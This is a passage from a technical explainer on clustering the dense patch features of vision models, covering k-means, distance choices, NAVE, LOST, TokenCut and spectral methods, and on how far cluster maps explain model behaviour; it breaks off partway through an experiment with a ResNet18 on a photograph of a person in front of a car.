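# Clustering the dense features of a vision model: what the clusters show and how far they explain its behaviour

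## What dense features are and what a map of their clusters claims

A computer vision model usually outputs a single answer for the whole image, such as a class name or a steering command. To produce it, the model computes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each location on a grid laid over the image. These vectors are its dense features. A clustering algorithm can sort them into groups, and colouring each grid location by its group gives a cluster map, a coarse picture in which locations of the same colour have similar vectors. The coloured regions often follow the outlines of objects, which makes the maps useful for inspecting a model but also easy to read more into than the computation supports.

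### From pixels to a grid of vectors

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes one number per position from a small window of pixels, and the next layer applies its own filters to those numbers, so positions in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image. The output of any layer is a block h high, w wide and d deep, which can be read as h × w vectors of length d, one per location. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) read it this way in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* to make convolutional networks comparable with transformers.

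A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image of H by W pixels into a grid of square patches P pixels on a side, giving N = HW/P² patches (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches; 8-pixel patches give 784. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a fixed-length vector called a token. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, because the rest of the computation would not otherwise depend on where a patch came from. There is also a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and the classifier takes its final state as input. Some later models add registers, extra tokens that the transformer can use for global computation instead of patch tokens.

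The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common "Base" size and 24 in "Large". In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network transforms each token separately. The layer adds these results to the token instead of replacing it, so the token for the top-left patch keeps its place in the grid through every layer.

For self-attention, the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair. A softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the average of all the values under those weights. Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole step is

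softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a key. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side and joins their results. Every patch therefore has four vectors at every layer that one could cluster: its query, key, value and token. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, clustered all four, and the choice matters a good deal to the resulting map.

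Attention can combine information from any positions in an image, whereas a single convolution combines only neighbouring ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found attention heads that use information from most of the image even in the lowest layers. The vector at a dog's ear may therefore hold information from anywhere in the photograph.

The model's encoder produces the features, and its head turns them into an answer, though the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) counts the head as the last of an encoder's four components, after the embedding, the backbone and the feature extractor. Cluster maps cover what comes before the head.

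### How training shapes the features

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different dense features if they were trained on different tasks. In supervised classification, the network learns to predict the label a person assigned to each image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformers this way. The labels in ImageNet, the standard dataset of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, do not mark where objects are in the image.

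*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training without labels. DINO is a form of self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The two networks receive different random crops of the same photograph. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution, p for the teacher and q for the student, and training adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ p log q. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The networks could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image, and DINO prevents this collapse by both subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening it.

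Researchers are still studying which part of the training method makes the features meaningful. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) traced the effect mainly to agreement between large crops of the same image, and found that small crops added little at equal compute. Caron and colleagues had found small crops well worth the compute they required, but judged them by classification accuracy. Sunagad and colleagues consider that a less reliable guide to later performance than matching corresponding parts across images.

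DINO's loss compares whole crops. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a loss on individual patches. It masked some of the student's patches and trained the student to match the teacher's output at those positions, using 142 million curated images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled up to 6.7 billion parameters and roughly 1.7 billion images. Classification kept improving with longer training, but segmentation from the patch features got worse after about 200,000 iterations because unrelated patches became similar to one another, a problem that directly affects clustering.

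DINOv3's remedy, Gram anchoring, works on the table of similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. If the rows of S are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and the rows of G are those of an earlier checkpoint, the added loss is ‖SSᵀ − GGᵀ‖². This lets the vectors change as long as their similarities to one another stay the same. Clustering by the angle between vectors depends only on those similarities, so DINOv3's training directly protects the property that a cluster map displays. However, *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that matching similarities within one view does not explicitly keep features consistent across views or keep a patch's appearance recoverable, and reports effects that vary with model size and with the checkpoint used as reference.

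Comparisons often include two other kinds of training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image's vector lies close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) by hiding 75% of each image's patches and having the network reconstruct the missing pixels. After training, they discarded the decoder, which does the reconstructing, and kept the encoder.

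### A dog on a lawn

A 224 × 224 photograph might show a brown dog on grass. A Base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches produces 196 patch tokens for it at the last layer, each a vector of 768 numbers. A user leaves out the class token and runs a clustering algorithm on the patch vectors with K = 2. The algorithm looks for two groups in which each vector is closer to its own group's mean, or centroid, than to the other's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the vector at the dog's ear has a similarity of 0.8 with the vector at its flank and 0.2 with a vector from the lawn, and the other patches follow the same pattern, the map shows a blocky orange dog shape on a blue background.

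The algorithm received 196 vectors in no particular order, without labels or coordinates, so if the orange patches form a connected region, the reason lies in the vectors. That reason need not be the dog, since the position embeddings also add information about each patch's location. The outline is blocky because each patch gets only one colour, even if it covers both fur and grass.

The idea of describing a pixel by the network activity above it is older than transformers. In *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*, Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) joined the activations of all units above a pixel into one vector, the hypercolumn. They did this because the last layer of a CNN can be too coarse to locate things precisely, while early layers are precise but don't capture what the things are. On a benchmark that requires both detecting and outlining objects,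 hypercolumns raised mean average precision from 49.7 to 60.0.

Interest in self-supervised transformers came from the attention maps that Caron and colleagues published in 2021. They compared the class token's query in DINO's last layer with the key of every patch and found that the high weights traced objects. To measure this, they kept the patches holding 60% of the attention and compared that region with the true object masks in PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of annotated photographs. The overlap was 45.9 out of 100 for a small DINO transformer, 27.3 for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0 for the random baseline. These maps show what the class token attends to, not which patches resemble each other. Later methods also compared patches with each other, typically using their keys. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) reports that keys localise better than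 queries or values.

Researchers still often inspect dense features by eye. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) opens its results with images that show the three main directions of variation in the patch features as red, green and blue, for its own model and for leading rivals. The colours in these images vary continuously, whereas a cluster map has hard borders. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, proposed cluster maps as a way of explaining encoders. Their method, NAVE, can enlarge the activations of several layers to a common size, join them at each location as in a hypercolumn, and cluster the result.

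### Similarity, object and use

Someone looking at the orange dog on the cluster map might conclude that the features of those patches are similar, that the model encodes one dog, or that the model recognised the dog by grouping the patches. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

The *similarity claim* is that the features at two locations are close under a stated distance. A cluster map is fairly direct evidence for this if the layer, the feature type and K are also given. The *object claim* is that the model encodes the two locations as belonging to one object. A map is weaker evidence for this, because a second brown dog next to the first may also come out orange, in which case the colour marks dogs in general, or brown fur, rather than a particular animal. The *use claim* is that the model's output depends on the grouping. Testing it requires an intervention, such as scrambling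 the features in the orange region and checking whether the answer changes more than it does after similar damage elsewhere.

An untrained network can satisfy the similarity claim while failing the object and use claims. If we cluster the last-layer patch tokens of a vision transformer with random weights for the dog photograph, the similarity claim may well hold, because brown patches start from similar pixel values and can end up with similar vectors. The object claim fails because the network has learned nothing about objects and could group a brown fence post with the dog. The use claim fails because the classifier in the design of Dosovitskiy and colleagues reads only the class token's final state, so overwriting every patch token after the last layer would not change the output. This is also true of a trained transformer of that design, even if its clusters match the dog's outline.

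Clustering shows which features are similar, and this is easily mistaken for evidence of how the model uses them. *Flex* (2024), a study of navigation from text instructions, clusters the patch features of a control policy "to elucidate the decision process". These features do lead to the policy's final decision layer, so the grouping could affect the decision. But clustering can't show whether it does, because it changes nothing inside the network.

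Cluster maps also differ from the heatmaps common in explainable AI. A heatmap starts from one output, such as the score for "dog", and assigns each pixel a number for its influence on that score, either by perturbing the input or by tracing the score back through the network. Choosing the score for "tennis ball" instead would change the heatmap but not the cluster map, which doesn't depend on any output. NAVE uses neither labels nor gradients, and Boubekki and colleagues state that it does not aim to explain the prediction. The lawn may have almost no influence on the "dog" score and still form the largest cluster, and two bright spots on a heatmap may have quite different features.

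### Probes and overlap scores

Researchers often examine what features contain with a probe, a small classifier trained on the features while the encoder's weights stay fixed. Adeli and colleagues joined the features at two dots on an image and trained a two-layer network to tell whether the dots lie on the same object. If such a probe succeeds, the features contain the information, but the model may not use it. A probe is therefore evidence about the object claim but leaves the use claim open. A linear probe measures only what is easy to extract from the features as they stand, so a poor result may not mean that the information is missing. For one MAE encoder, He and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after retraining the whole encoder on the task.

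The basic measure for comparing a cluster with a labelled region is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose the dog fills 60 of the 196 patches and the orange cluster has 50, of which 40 lie on the dog. The union is 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 patches, so the IoU is 40/70, or 0.57. The blue cluster and the grass share 126 patches out of a union of 156, which gives an IoU of 0.81.

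The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over the classes, here 0.69. Clusters have no names, so someone must decide which one counts as "dog" before computing the IoU. Yu and colleagues choose the one-to-one matching of clusters to labels that gives the best result over the whole test set. Siméoni and colleagues also report mIoU, but for a linear layer trained with labels on the patch features, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

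AP@50% is a cruder measure. Boubekki and colleagues use it to mean the share of images in which a chosen box overlaps at least one labelled object's box with an IoU above one half. They draw a box for each cluster and use the labels to choose the best one, and they acknowledge that this inflates the score. With five clusters per image and the largest box that fits inside each cluster, an untrained transformer reaches 45.2% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and nearness without a neural network, reaches 43.1%.

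## How to build a cluster map: layer, feature type, distance and algorithm

To make a cluster map, a user picks a layer, a feature type, a way of measuring distance between vectors, and an algorithm that sorts the vectors into groups. Different choices can produce quite different maps from the same photograph and network, so two patches that share a colour in one map may not share it in another.

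### Layer and feature type

A 12-layer transformer with four feature types at every layer offers 48 sets of patch vectors for each image. The usual advice has been to take the keys, largely because of *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021). *Deep ViT Features* compared the four types in DINO by picking a point in one image and looking for similar patches in another. The keys gave slightly cleaner results, with less response to background clutter. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) found a larger difference with LOST, their method for finding one object in a single image. Using keys from DINO's last layer, LOST drew a box that overlapped a labelled object by more than half in 61.9% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, compared with 50.5% using values and 30.8% using queries.

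Both comparisons used DINO. Yu and colleagues compared all four feature types at every layer of ten models, scoring the clusters against 27 classes in COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs with labels for background as well as objects. Tokens did best in every model except the large MAE. In DINO the keys were nearly as good, so a study of DINO alone could easily miss the difference. A second test, matching points such as a horse's ear between pairs of photographs, showed the same pattern. DINO's keys matched 34.9% of the points and its tokens 35.5%, while DINOv3's keys matched 39.2% and its tokens 57.9%.

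Keys do worst in models that learn by predicting masked patches, among which Yu and colleagues count MAE, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The keys in these models cluster largely by position in the frame, so they are a poor record of what a patch shows. For example, MAE's keys from the bottom-left corner fall into the same cluster in image after image. Attention compares queries with keys, so keys that encode position make patches attend to their neighbours. This probably helps the model fill in a hidden patch from its surroundings.

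The best feature type depends on the task as well as the model. Yu and colleagues point out that TokenCut, a method described below that also uses DINO's keys, is used to find an object's outline within one image, while their own test measures whether the same class forms the same cluster across a dataset. Keys may still be a good choice for mapping a single photograph with DINO.

The best layer is often an intermediate one. In DINO and a supervised transformer, *Deep ViT Features* found that early layers mostly encode position and that content becomes more prominent in later layers. In some models, the last few layers then lose local detail. On the point-matching test, the Base-size supervised transformer did best at layer 9 of 12 and CLIP at layer 8, while DINOv3 peaked at layer 11 and iBOT at the last. Yu and colleagues suggest that the final layers of supervised models and CLIP summarise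 the image as a whole, because training rewards a correct label or caption match rather than an accurate description of each patch. When a point was chosen in one image, these models' last-layer tokens often responded to it all over the other image, including in irrelevant background.

Yu and colleagues had labels to score against, so they could choose the best layer for each model. A user without labels has to look at several layers and should report having done so, since a map picked from 12 candidates because it looked good is weaker evidence than one from a layer fixed in advance.

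Even "last-layer token" is ambiguous, because vision transformers usually end with a layer normalisation and tokens can be taken before or after it. This step standardises the numbers within each token and then rescales each dimension by a learned amount. Taking DINOv3's tokens after it instead of before raised the mIoU of the clusters by more than 15 points in both the Base and the Large model. For MoCo v3, another self-supervised transformer, the same step lowered the score by 6.4 points. Yu and colleagues do not establish why DINOv3 is so sensitive to it.

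### Distance

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can pair the same features differently. For example, three two-dimensional features might be A = (1, 0.2), B = (5, 1) and C = (1, 1). The Euclidean distance between A and C is 0.8, and between A and B it is √(4² + 0.8²), or about 4.1, so Euclidean distance pairs A with C. Cosine similarity pairs A with B, because B is exactly five times A and the two therefore point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1. The cosine similarity of A and C is 0.83 (their dot product, 1.2, divided by the product of their lengths, 1.44).

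The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance depends on whether the length of a feature vector should count. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is the better measure if length mostly reflects how strongly a patch activates the network and direction reflects what the patch shows. With Euclidean distance, a few unusually long vectors can form their own cluster, and some transformers produce such vectors in patches of plain background.

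Cosine similarity has a weakness too, because it depends on the position of the origin. Adding 10 to every number in the example leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, but the cosine similarity of A and C becomes 0.999 and that of A and B 0.993, so A now pairs with C instead of B. Real features may share a large common component like this. Subtracting the mean vector before computing cosines removes it and can change the map.

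For vectors x and y of length one, the two measures agree, because

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y).

Scaling every feature to length one and then using an ordinary Euclidean algorithm is therefore a common way to cluster by direction.

### K-means

K-means is the usual algorithm for the last step. It receives the vectors x₁ to x_N and the number of clusters K, and looks for K centroids c₁ to c_K and an assignment a(i) of each vector to a cluster that make

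J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c_{a(i)}‖²

as small as possible. J is the total squared distance from the vectors to their centroids. The algorithm starts from K initial centroids and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each vector to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J. The first assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest centroid. The second moves each centroid to the mean of its cluster, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the cluster's vectors. Since there are only finitely many ways to assign the vectors, the process eventually stops.

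Suppose the features are the single numbers 0, 2, 9 and 11, K is 2, and the centroids start at 0 and 2. The first assignment puts 0 alone and the other three together, with J = 130. The second centroid moves to their mean, 7.33, and J drops to 44.7. Now 2 is closer to the first centroid, so it moves to that cluster, and J falls to 20.2. The centroids move to 1 and 10, J falls to 4, and nothing changes after that.

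The stopping point may not be the best one. For example, four vectors at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high give J = 1 when split into a left and a right pair. But if the initial centroids are the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, the algorithm keeps the top and bottom pairs, and J stays at 16. Users therefore run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Comparing the runs also shows which cluster borders depend on the start.

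Hierarchical clustering has no random start, so it gives the same result on every run. With Ward's method, every patch begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases J the least. For clusters of sizes m and n, the increase is mn/(m + n) times the squared distance between their centroids. The computation grows with the square of the number of patches.

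Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, clustered DINOv3 features with Ward's method to divide an image into regions, typically 16 to 128. They then measured how blocking each region affected the output of a different model, which reasons about images in text. This is a sensible way to get regions that people can recognise, but the map describes DINOv3's features, not those of the model under study.

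### One image or many

A user can run k-means on the patches of one image or on the pooled patches of many. When k-means runs on the dog photograph alone, an orange patch is nearer to the other orange patches than to the blue ones. Orange may mark something else in the next photograph, because the algorithm numbers its clusters afresh each time. With K = 2, a photograph of an empty lawn also gets two colours, perhaps for sunlit and shaded grass.

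With shared centroids, the algorithm fits one set of clusters to patches from many images, then assigns each patch to the nearest centroid. If the dog is orange in the maps of two photographs, its patches in both are nearest to the same centroid, which supports the claim that their features are similar. Some clusters may not appear in a given image, so the absence of orange from the map of the empty lawn shows that none of its patches were nearest to the orange centroid.

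Yu and colleagues fitted 27 shared centroids with an online form of k-means, which updates the centroids slightly with each small batch of images. They took the starting centroids from the main directions of variation in about 2,300 images, then ran 5,000 steps of 24 images each, comparing vectors by cosine similarity. Because the centroids are shared across images, they can also see whether a cluster appears in the same part of the frame throughout a dataset, which a map of one image cannot show.

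*Deep ViT Features* used shared clusters on sets ranging from two images to thousands. The method pools the keys from all images and runs k-means on them. It keeps as foreground the clusters that receive a lot of the class token's attention in most of the images. A second round of k-means on the foreground alone divides it into parts. In photographs of a bicycle and a unicycle, the tyres, spokes and saddles each had the same colour in both images.

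Shared centroids also make the task harder. Koenig, Schambach and Otterbach (2023), in *Uncovering the Inner Workings of STEGO for Safe Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, applied k-means with cosine similarity to DINO features from all of COCO-Stuff and got an mIoU of 13.0. A linear probe on the same features reached 44.4. The features therefore held far more class information than the clusters captured. K-means gives weight to every direction in which the features vary, whether or not it relates to class, while a probe can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones.

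Koenig and colleagues studied STEGO, which trains a small network to compress frozen DINO features, from 768 dimensions to 90 for COCO-Stuff. This raised the clustering score to 28.2, while the linear probe's score fell slightly, to 41.1. They attribute the better clusters to both the lower dimension and STEGO's non-linear transformation of the features. A class without its own colour in a cluster map may still be easy to identify from the features.

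### NAVE, line by line

Most of the choices so far involve a single layer. NAVE, the cluster-map method from the previous section, can combine several. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, the current version of their paper, set it out as a short program. The user supplies a batch of images, K, and a list of blocks, which are groups of layers in a CNN or single layers in a transformer. The program then does the following:

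1. Create an empty table with one row for each location in the shallowest selected block, for every image in the batch.
2. Run the images through the encoder one block at a time. If a block is on the list, continue with steps 3 to 6 for its output.
3. Upsample the output to the grid of the shallowest selected block, since deeper blocks of a CNN usually have coarser grids.
4. Normalise by dividing the vector at each location by its length.
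5. Scale the result by C_min/(1 + C_b), where C_b is the number of channels in this block, meaning the length of its feature vectors, and C_min is the number in the shallowest selected block.
6. Concatenate by adding the vectors to the table as new columns.
7. After the last block, run k-means on the rows and colour each location by its cluster.

Boubekki and colleagues name each setting after the blocks it uses, so N34 uses blocks 3 and 4. They found the last three blocks most informative for small residual networks, a common type of CNN, and the last two for ResNet50 and larger ones. For transformers, they recommend using only the final block. With only one block, steps 3 and 5 have no effect on the clusters, and NAVE reduces to k-means on tokens scaled to length one.

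Including more layers does not always improve the clusters. Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to identify the species in bird photographs from the share of the image that each cluster covered. It reached 66.0% with N34, compared with 61.6% for block 4 alone and 54.6% for blocks 2 to 4. The maps that included block 2 followed the edges in the image more closely, but their clusters were less useful for identifying the species.

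Normalising and scaling are meant to stop blocks with many channels from dominating the distances. Boubekki and colleagues tested each step by switching it off. The table gives their results for ResNet50 as the percentage of images classified correctly on STL-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and as AP@50% on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Test and blocks | Both steps (default) | Scaling only | Normalisation only | Neither |
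|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, blocks 2–4 | 86.2 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| STL-10, blocks 3–4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| MNIST, blocks 2–4 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, blocks 3–4 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| VOC 2007, blocks 2–4 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| VOC 2007, blocks 3–4 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 |

With blocks 2 to 4, the default was the worst of the four settings on both classification tests but the best at locating objects. On STL-10, it scored four points lower than normalisation alone and also lower than doing nothing.

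The default scaling favours shallow features. After step 4, each block contributes a vector of length one however many channels it has, so the imbalance is already gone. Step 5 then shrinks the blocks with more channels. If the shallowest block has 512 channels and a deeper one has 1,024, the factors are about 1 and 0.5, so a given difference in the deeper block adds only a quarter as much to the squared distance. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that the shallowest block confuses the classifier, which would explain why removing the scaling helped.

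NAVE can run on one image but recommends fitting the centroids on a set of images from the same class. By default, it fits one k-means per class and merges all the centroids, so ten classes with K = 20 give 200 clusters. This keeps colours consistent within a class and lets the user interpret a cluster by looking at the training patches nearest its centroid. But it requires class labels, which the method otherwise doesn't need. Grass behind dogs and grass behind horses may also get different colours simply because each class was fitted separately.

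### Graph methods: LOST and TokenCut

Another family of methods treats the patches of an image as points in a network, or graph, and links similar patches. These methods usually divide the image into an object and its background instead of K groups.

LOST links two patches if the dot product of their keys is zero or more, and the patch with the fewest links (the lowest degree) becomes the seed. This method assumes that patches of an object correlate positively with each other and negatively with the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. If the dog fills 60 of 196 patches and the correlations hold perfectly, each dog patch has 60 links (counting one to itself) and each lawn patch has 136, so the seed is a dog patch. In a close-up where the dog fills 120 patches, each lawn patch has only 76 links, so the seed is a lawn patch. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge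 this failure.

One seed tends to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so LOST takes the 100 patches with the lowest degrees and keeps those that correlate positively with the seed. It assigns a patch to the object if its dot products with these patches sum to zero or more. LOST then keeps the connected region that contains the original seed and draws a box around it. Using only the original seed reduced the share of correct boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 61.9% to 38.3%.

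Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, replaced the seed with a division of the whole graph. Their method, TokenCut, also takes DINO's last-layer keys. It gives the link between two patches a weight of 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. It then looks for the split into sets A and B that minimises the normalised cut,

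Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V).

C(A, B) is the total weight of the links between A and B, which the split would cut. C(A, V) is the total weight of the links from A to all patches, including those in A.

The denominators prevent the method from cutting off a single odd patch. Imagine that the dog fills 60 patches, the lawn 135, and a red ball one, and that only patches of the same thing are similar. Separating the ball cuts 195 weak links with a total weight of 0.00195. Separating the dog cuts 8,160 weak links with a total weight of 0.0816, so a method that minimised C(A, B) alone would choose the ball. But the ball has little link weight to divide by, so its normalised cut is about 0.0019, compared with about 0.00003 for the dog. TokenCut therefore separates the dog.

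Checking every possible split would take far too long. TokenCut therefore gives each patch i a number yᵢ, which can take any value, and solves

(D − E)y = λDy,

where E is the table of link weights and D is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total link weight. The solutions y are eigenvectors and the λ are their eigenvalues. A small λ means that strongly linked patches have similar numbers, because yᵀ(D − E)y equals the sum of Eᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)² over all pairs. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and belongs to the useless solution in which all patches have the same number. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue gives the best non-trivial division.

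TokenCut splits the patches at the mean of these numbers. It takes the side containing the largest absolute value as the foreground and keeps that side's largest connected region. On PASCAL VOC 2007 it drew a correct box in 68.8% of images, compared with 61.9% for LOST on the same features. Changing the similarity threshold to anything between 0 and 0.3 lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Splitting at the mean was less robust. It did better than two clustering algorithms on both PASCAL VOC sets, but worse than either on COCO20K, a sample of about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

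LOST and TokenCut return an object even if the image has none, and both can treat overlapping objects as one. A clean outline from either method is good evidence that the object's patches differ from the rest of the image, but not that the features fall into exactly two groups, because the method allows only two.

### Colouring by principal components

The smooth red, green and blue feature images in the previous section come from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of the first three directions supplies one colour.

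These images preserve gradual change, which k-means splits with a hard border somewhere. But they show only three of several hundred directions, so two patches with the same colour may differ greatly in the fourth. K-means uses all directions when it computes distances.

Boubekki and colleagues compared k-means and PCA on a portrait with flowers, using features from a small DINOv2 model. With three clusters, k-means separated the woman's hair from the flowers, and adding clusters divided the scene more finely. PCA isolated only the face correctly and merged the hair with the flowers, and using more than six components hardly changed its result. They conclude that k-means recovers the layout of a scene more accurately.

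The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA, though. To get groups from it, Boubekki and colleagues assigned each location to the component with the largest absolute value. This puts patches at opposite ends of a component in the same group, although they differ strongly and would have clearly different colours in the usual red, green and blue image. Their result shows that PCA is a poor way to make hard groups, but it is weaker evidence about PCA's use as a picture. It often helps to compare the cluster map with the PCA image, since k-means may have imposed a border that crosses a smooth gradient there.

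### Clustering all layers at once

Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*, avoid choosing a layer by extending the eigenvector approach to the whole network. They build a separate graph for every attention head in every layer, with link weights exp(QKᵀ/√d), which are the attention weights before the softmax divides them by their sum. They then look for one set of patch vectors X that suits all the graphs on average, by maximising

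E_A[g(X)ᵀ D_A⁻¹ A g(X)], subject to XᵀX = I.

Here A is the table of link weights for one graph, D_A holds each patch's total weight, and E_A is the average over graphs. The function g resizes X to the grid of the layer in question. The constraint keeps the columns of X from all becoming the same. Solving this exactly for a large network would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the solution by gradient descent, in about 2,000 steps per image, and then run k-means on X.

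They tested the method on PASCAL VOC, giving each region the label it overlapped most. The method helped most with models for which a user is least likely to guess the right layer. For CLIP, the mIoU was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for k-means on the final features, and for MAE it was 0.74, compared with 0.48. The gain for DINO was much smaller, from 0.74 to 0.78, which fits the evidence that DINO's last layer already groups patches well.

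Using every layer has drawbacks. In a trial on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the full set of layers scored 0.75, while the later layers alone scored 0.80. A map built from every layer also cannot show where in the network a grouping arises, because it averages over them.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two kinds of graph linking patches across images in Stable Diffusion. One used query-key similarity and the other used value-value similarity. On street scenes, the query-key graph separated buildings, cars and people on the left from those on the right. The value graph grouped them by kind, with cars in one group and people in another. Zhang and colleagues call these the "where" and "what" pathways.

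Their measurements support the distinction. The value graph reached an mIoU of 25.4 on the 27 classes of COCO-Stuff, and the query-key graph reached 12.4. When they split each class into a left and a right version, the query-key graph did better, with 10.1 against 5.1 for the value graph. This fits how attention works, since queries and keys determine which patches exchange information, and values are that information.

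It does not hold equally well for other models and methods. With DINO features, LOST found objects more often by comparing keys with keys than values with values, the opposite of what a simple rule of "keys for where, values for what" would predict. When Siméoni and colleagues chose LOST's seed by comparing queries with keys instead, the share of correct boxes dropped to about 31%. Because the choice of comparison can change the result this much, a user has to report which vectors the map compares as well as which layer they come from.

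## How many clusters to ask for, and whether the boundaries are in the features

*Reproducible k-means clustering in galaxy feature data from the GAMA survey* (2018) points out that k-means always converges to a solution, even if the data have no cluster structure. A border on a cluster map can therefore mark either a sharp change in the features or a place where k-means divided a gradual change to produce the number of clusters the user asked for.

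### Eleven patches without a gap

Suppose an image has eleven patches, and their features are the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. These features are evenly spaced, so there is no natural place for a border. With K = 2, k-means can still put 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 10 in the other. The centroids are then 2 and 7.5, and J, the total squared distance to the centroids, is 10 + 17.5 = 27.5. Putting 0 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other gives the same J.

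The algorithm can stop at either split, because the middle patch is 2.5 from its own centroid and 3 from the other in both. Starting centroids of 0 and 9 lead to the first split, and 1 and 10 lead to the second. The middle patch therefore changes colour between runs, and keeping the run with the lowest J doesn't prevent this.

This instability is a useful warning, but it depends on the symmetry of the example. Without the patch at 10, the single best split puts five patches in each cluster, with J = 20 compared with 22.5 for the next best. A user who keeps the best of several runs will get the same map every time, although the features are still evenly spaced.

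We can't choose K by minimising J either, because the lowest possible J never rises as K grows. For the eleven patches it is 110 with one cluster, 27.5 with two, 12 with three, 6.5 with four and 0 with eleven. Boubekki and colleagues suggest the elbow method, which picks the K after which J stops falling steeply. Here the curve bends most sharply at K = 2, so the method picks two clusters even though the patches don't form separate groups.

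The silhouette score accounts for the separation between clusters. If a is a patch's mean distance to the other patches in its cluster, and b is its mean distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster, the patch's score is (b − a)/max(a, b). The middle patch scores exactly 0, which correctly shows that it fits neither cluster better than the other. But the average over all eleven patches is 0.56, which a user could easily take as evidence of two real groups.

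*vividRGB* (2026) used silhouette scores on held-out data to choose the number of clusters for DINOv3 patch features, trying values from 3 to 12. Among the values whose scores were within one standard error of the best, it chose the one closest to five. The preference for five makes the maps easier to read but isn't based on the features. *vividRGB* therefore describes the result as a summary of variation in appearance, not an estimate of a known number of biological groups.

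Sometimes the scores barely differ between values of K. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) clustered DINO's attention heads instead of its patches. They chose K = 5 using the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between their centroids (lower is better). The index ranged only from 1.717 to 1.737 for K between 3 and 10, a difference of about 1%. Reporting the whole curve, and not just the chosen K, lets readers see how small the differences are.

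### The person who appears at K = 10

An experiment in the first version of the NAVE paper, from November 2024, shows how a low K can mislead. Boubekki and colleagues expected an encoder to be unlikely to give a cluster to something it had never learned about, such as a person. They clustered the features of three ResNet18 networks on a photograph of a person in front of a car, running the clustering twenty times for each network. One network was untrained, one was trained on STL-10, whose ten classes include cars but not people, and one was trained on ImageNet.

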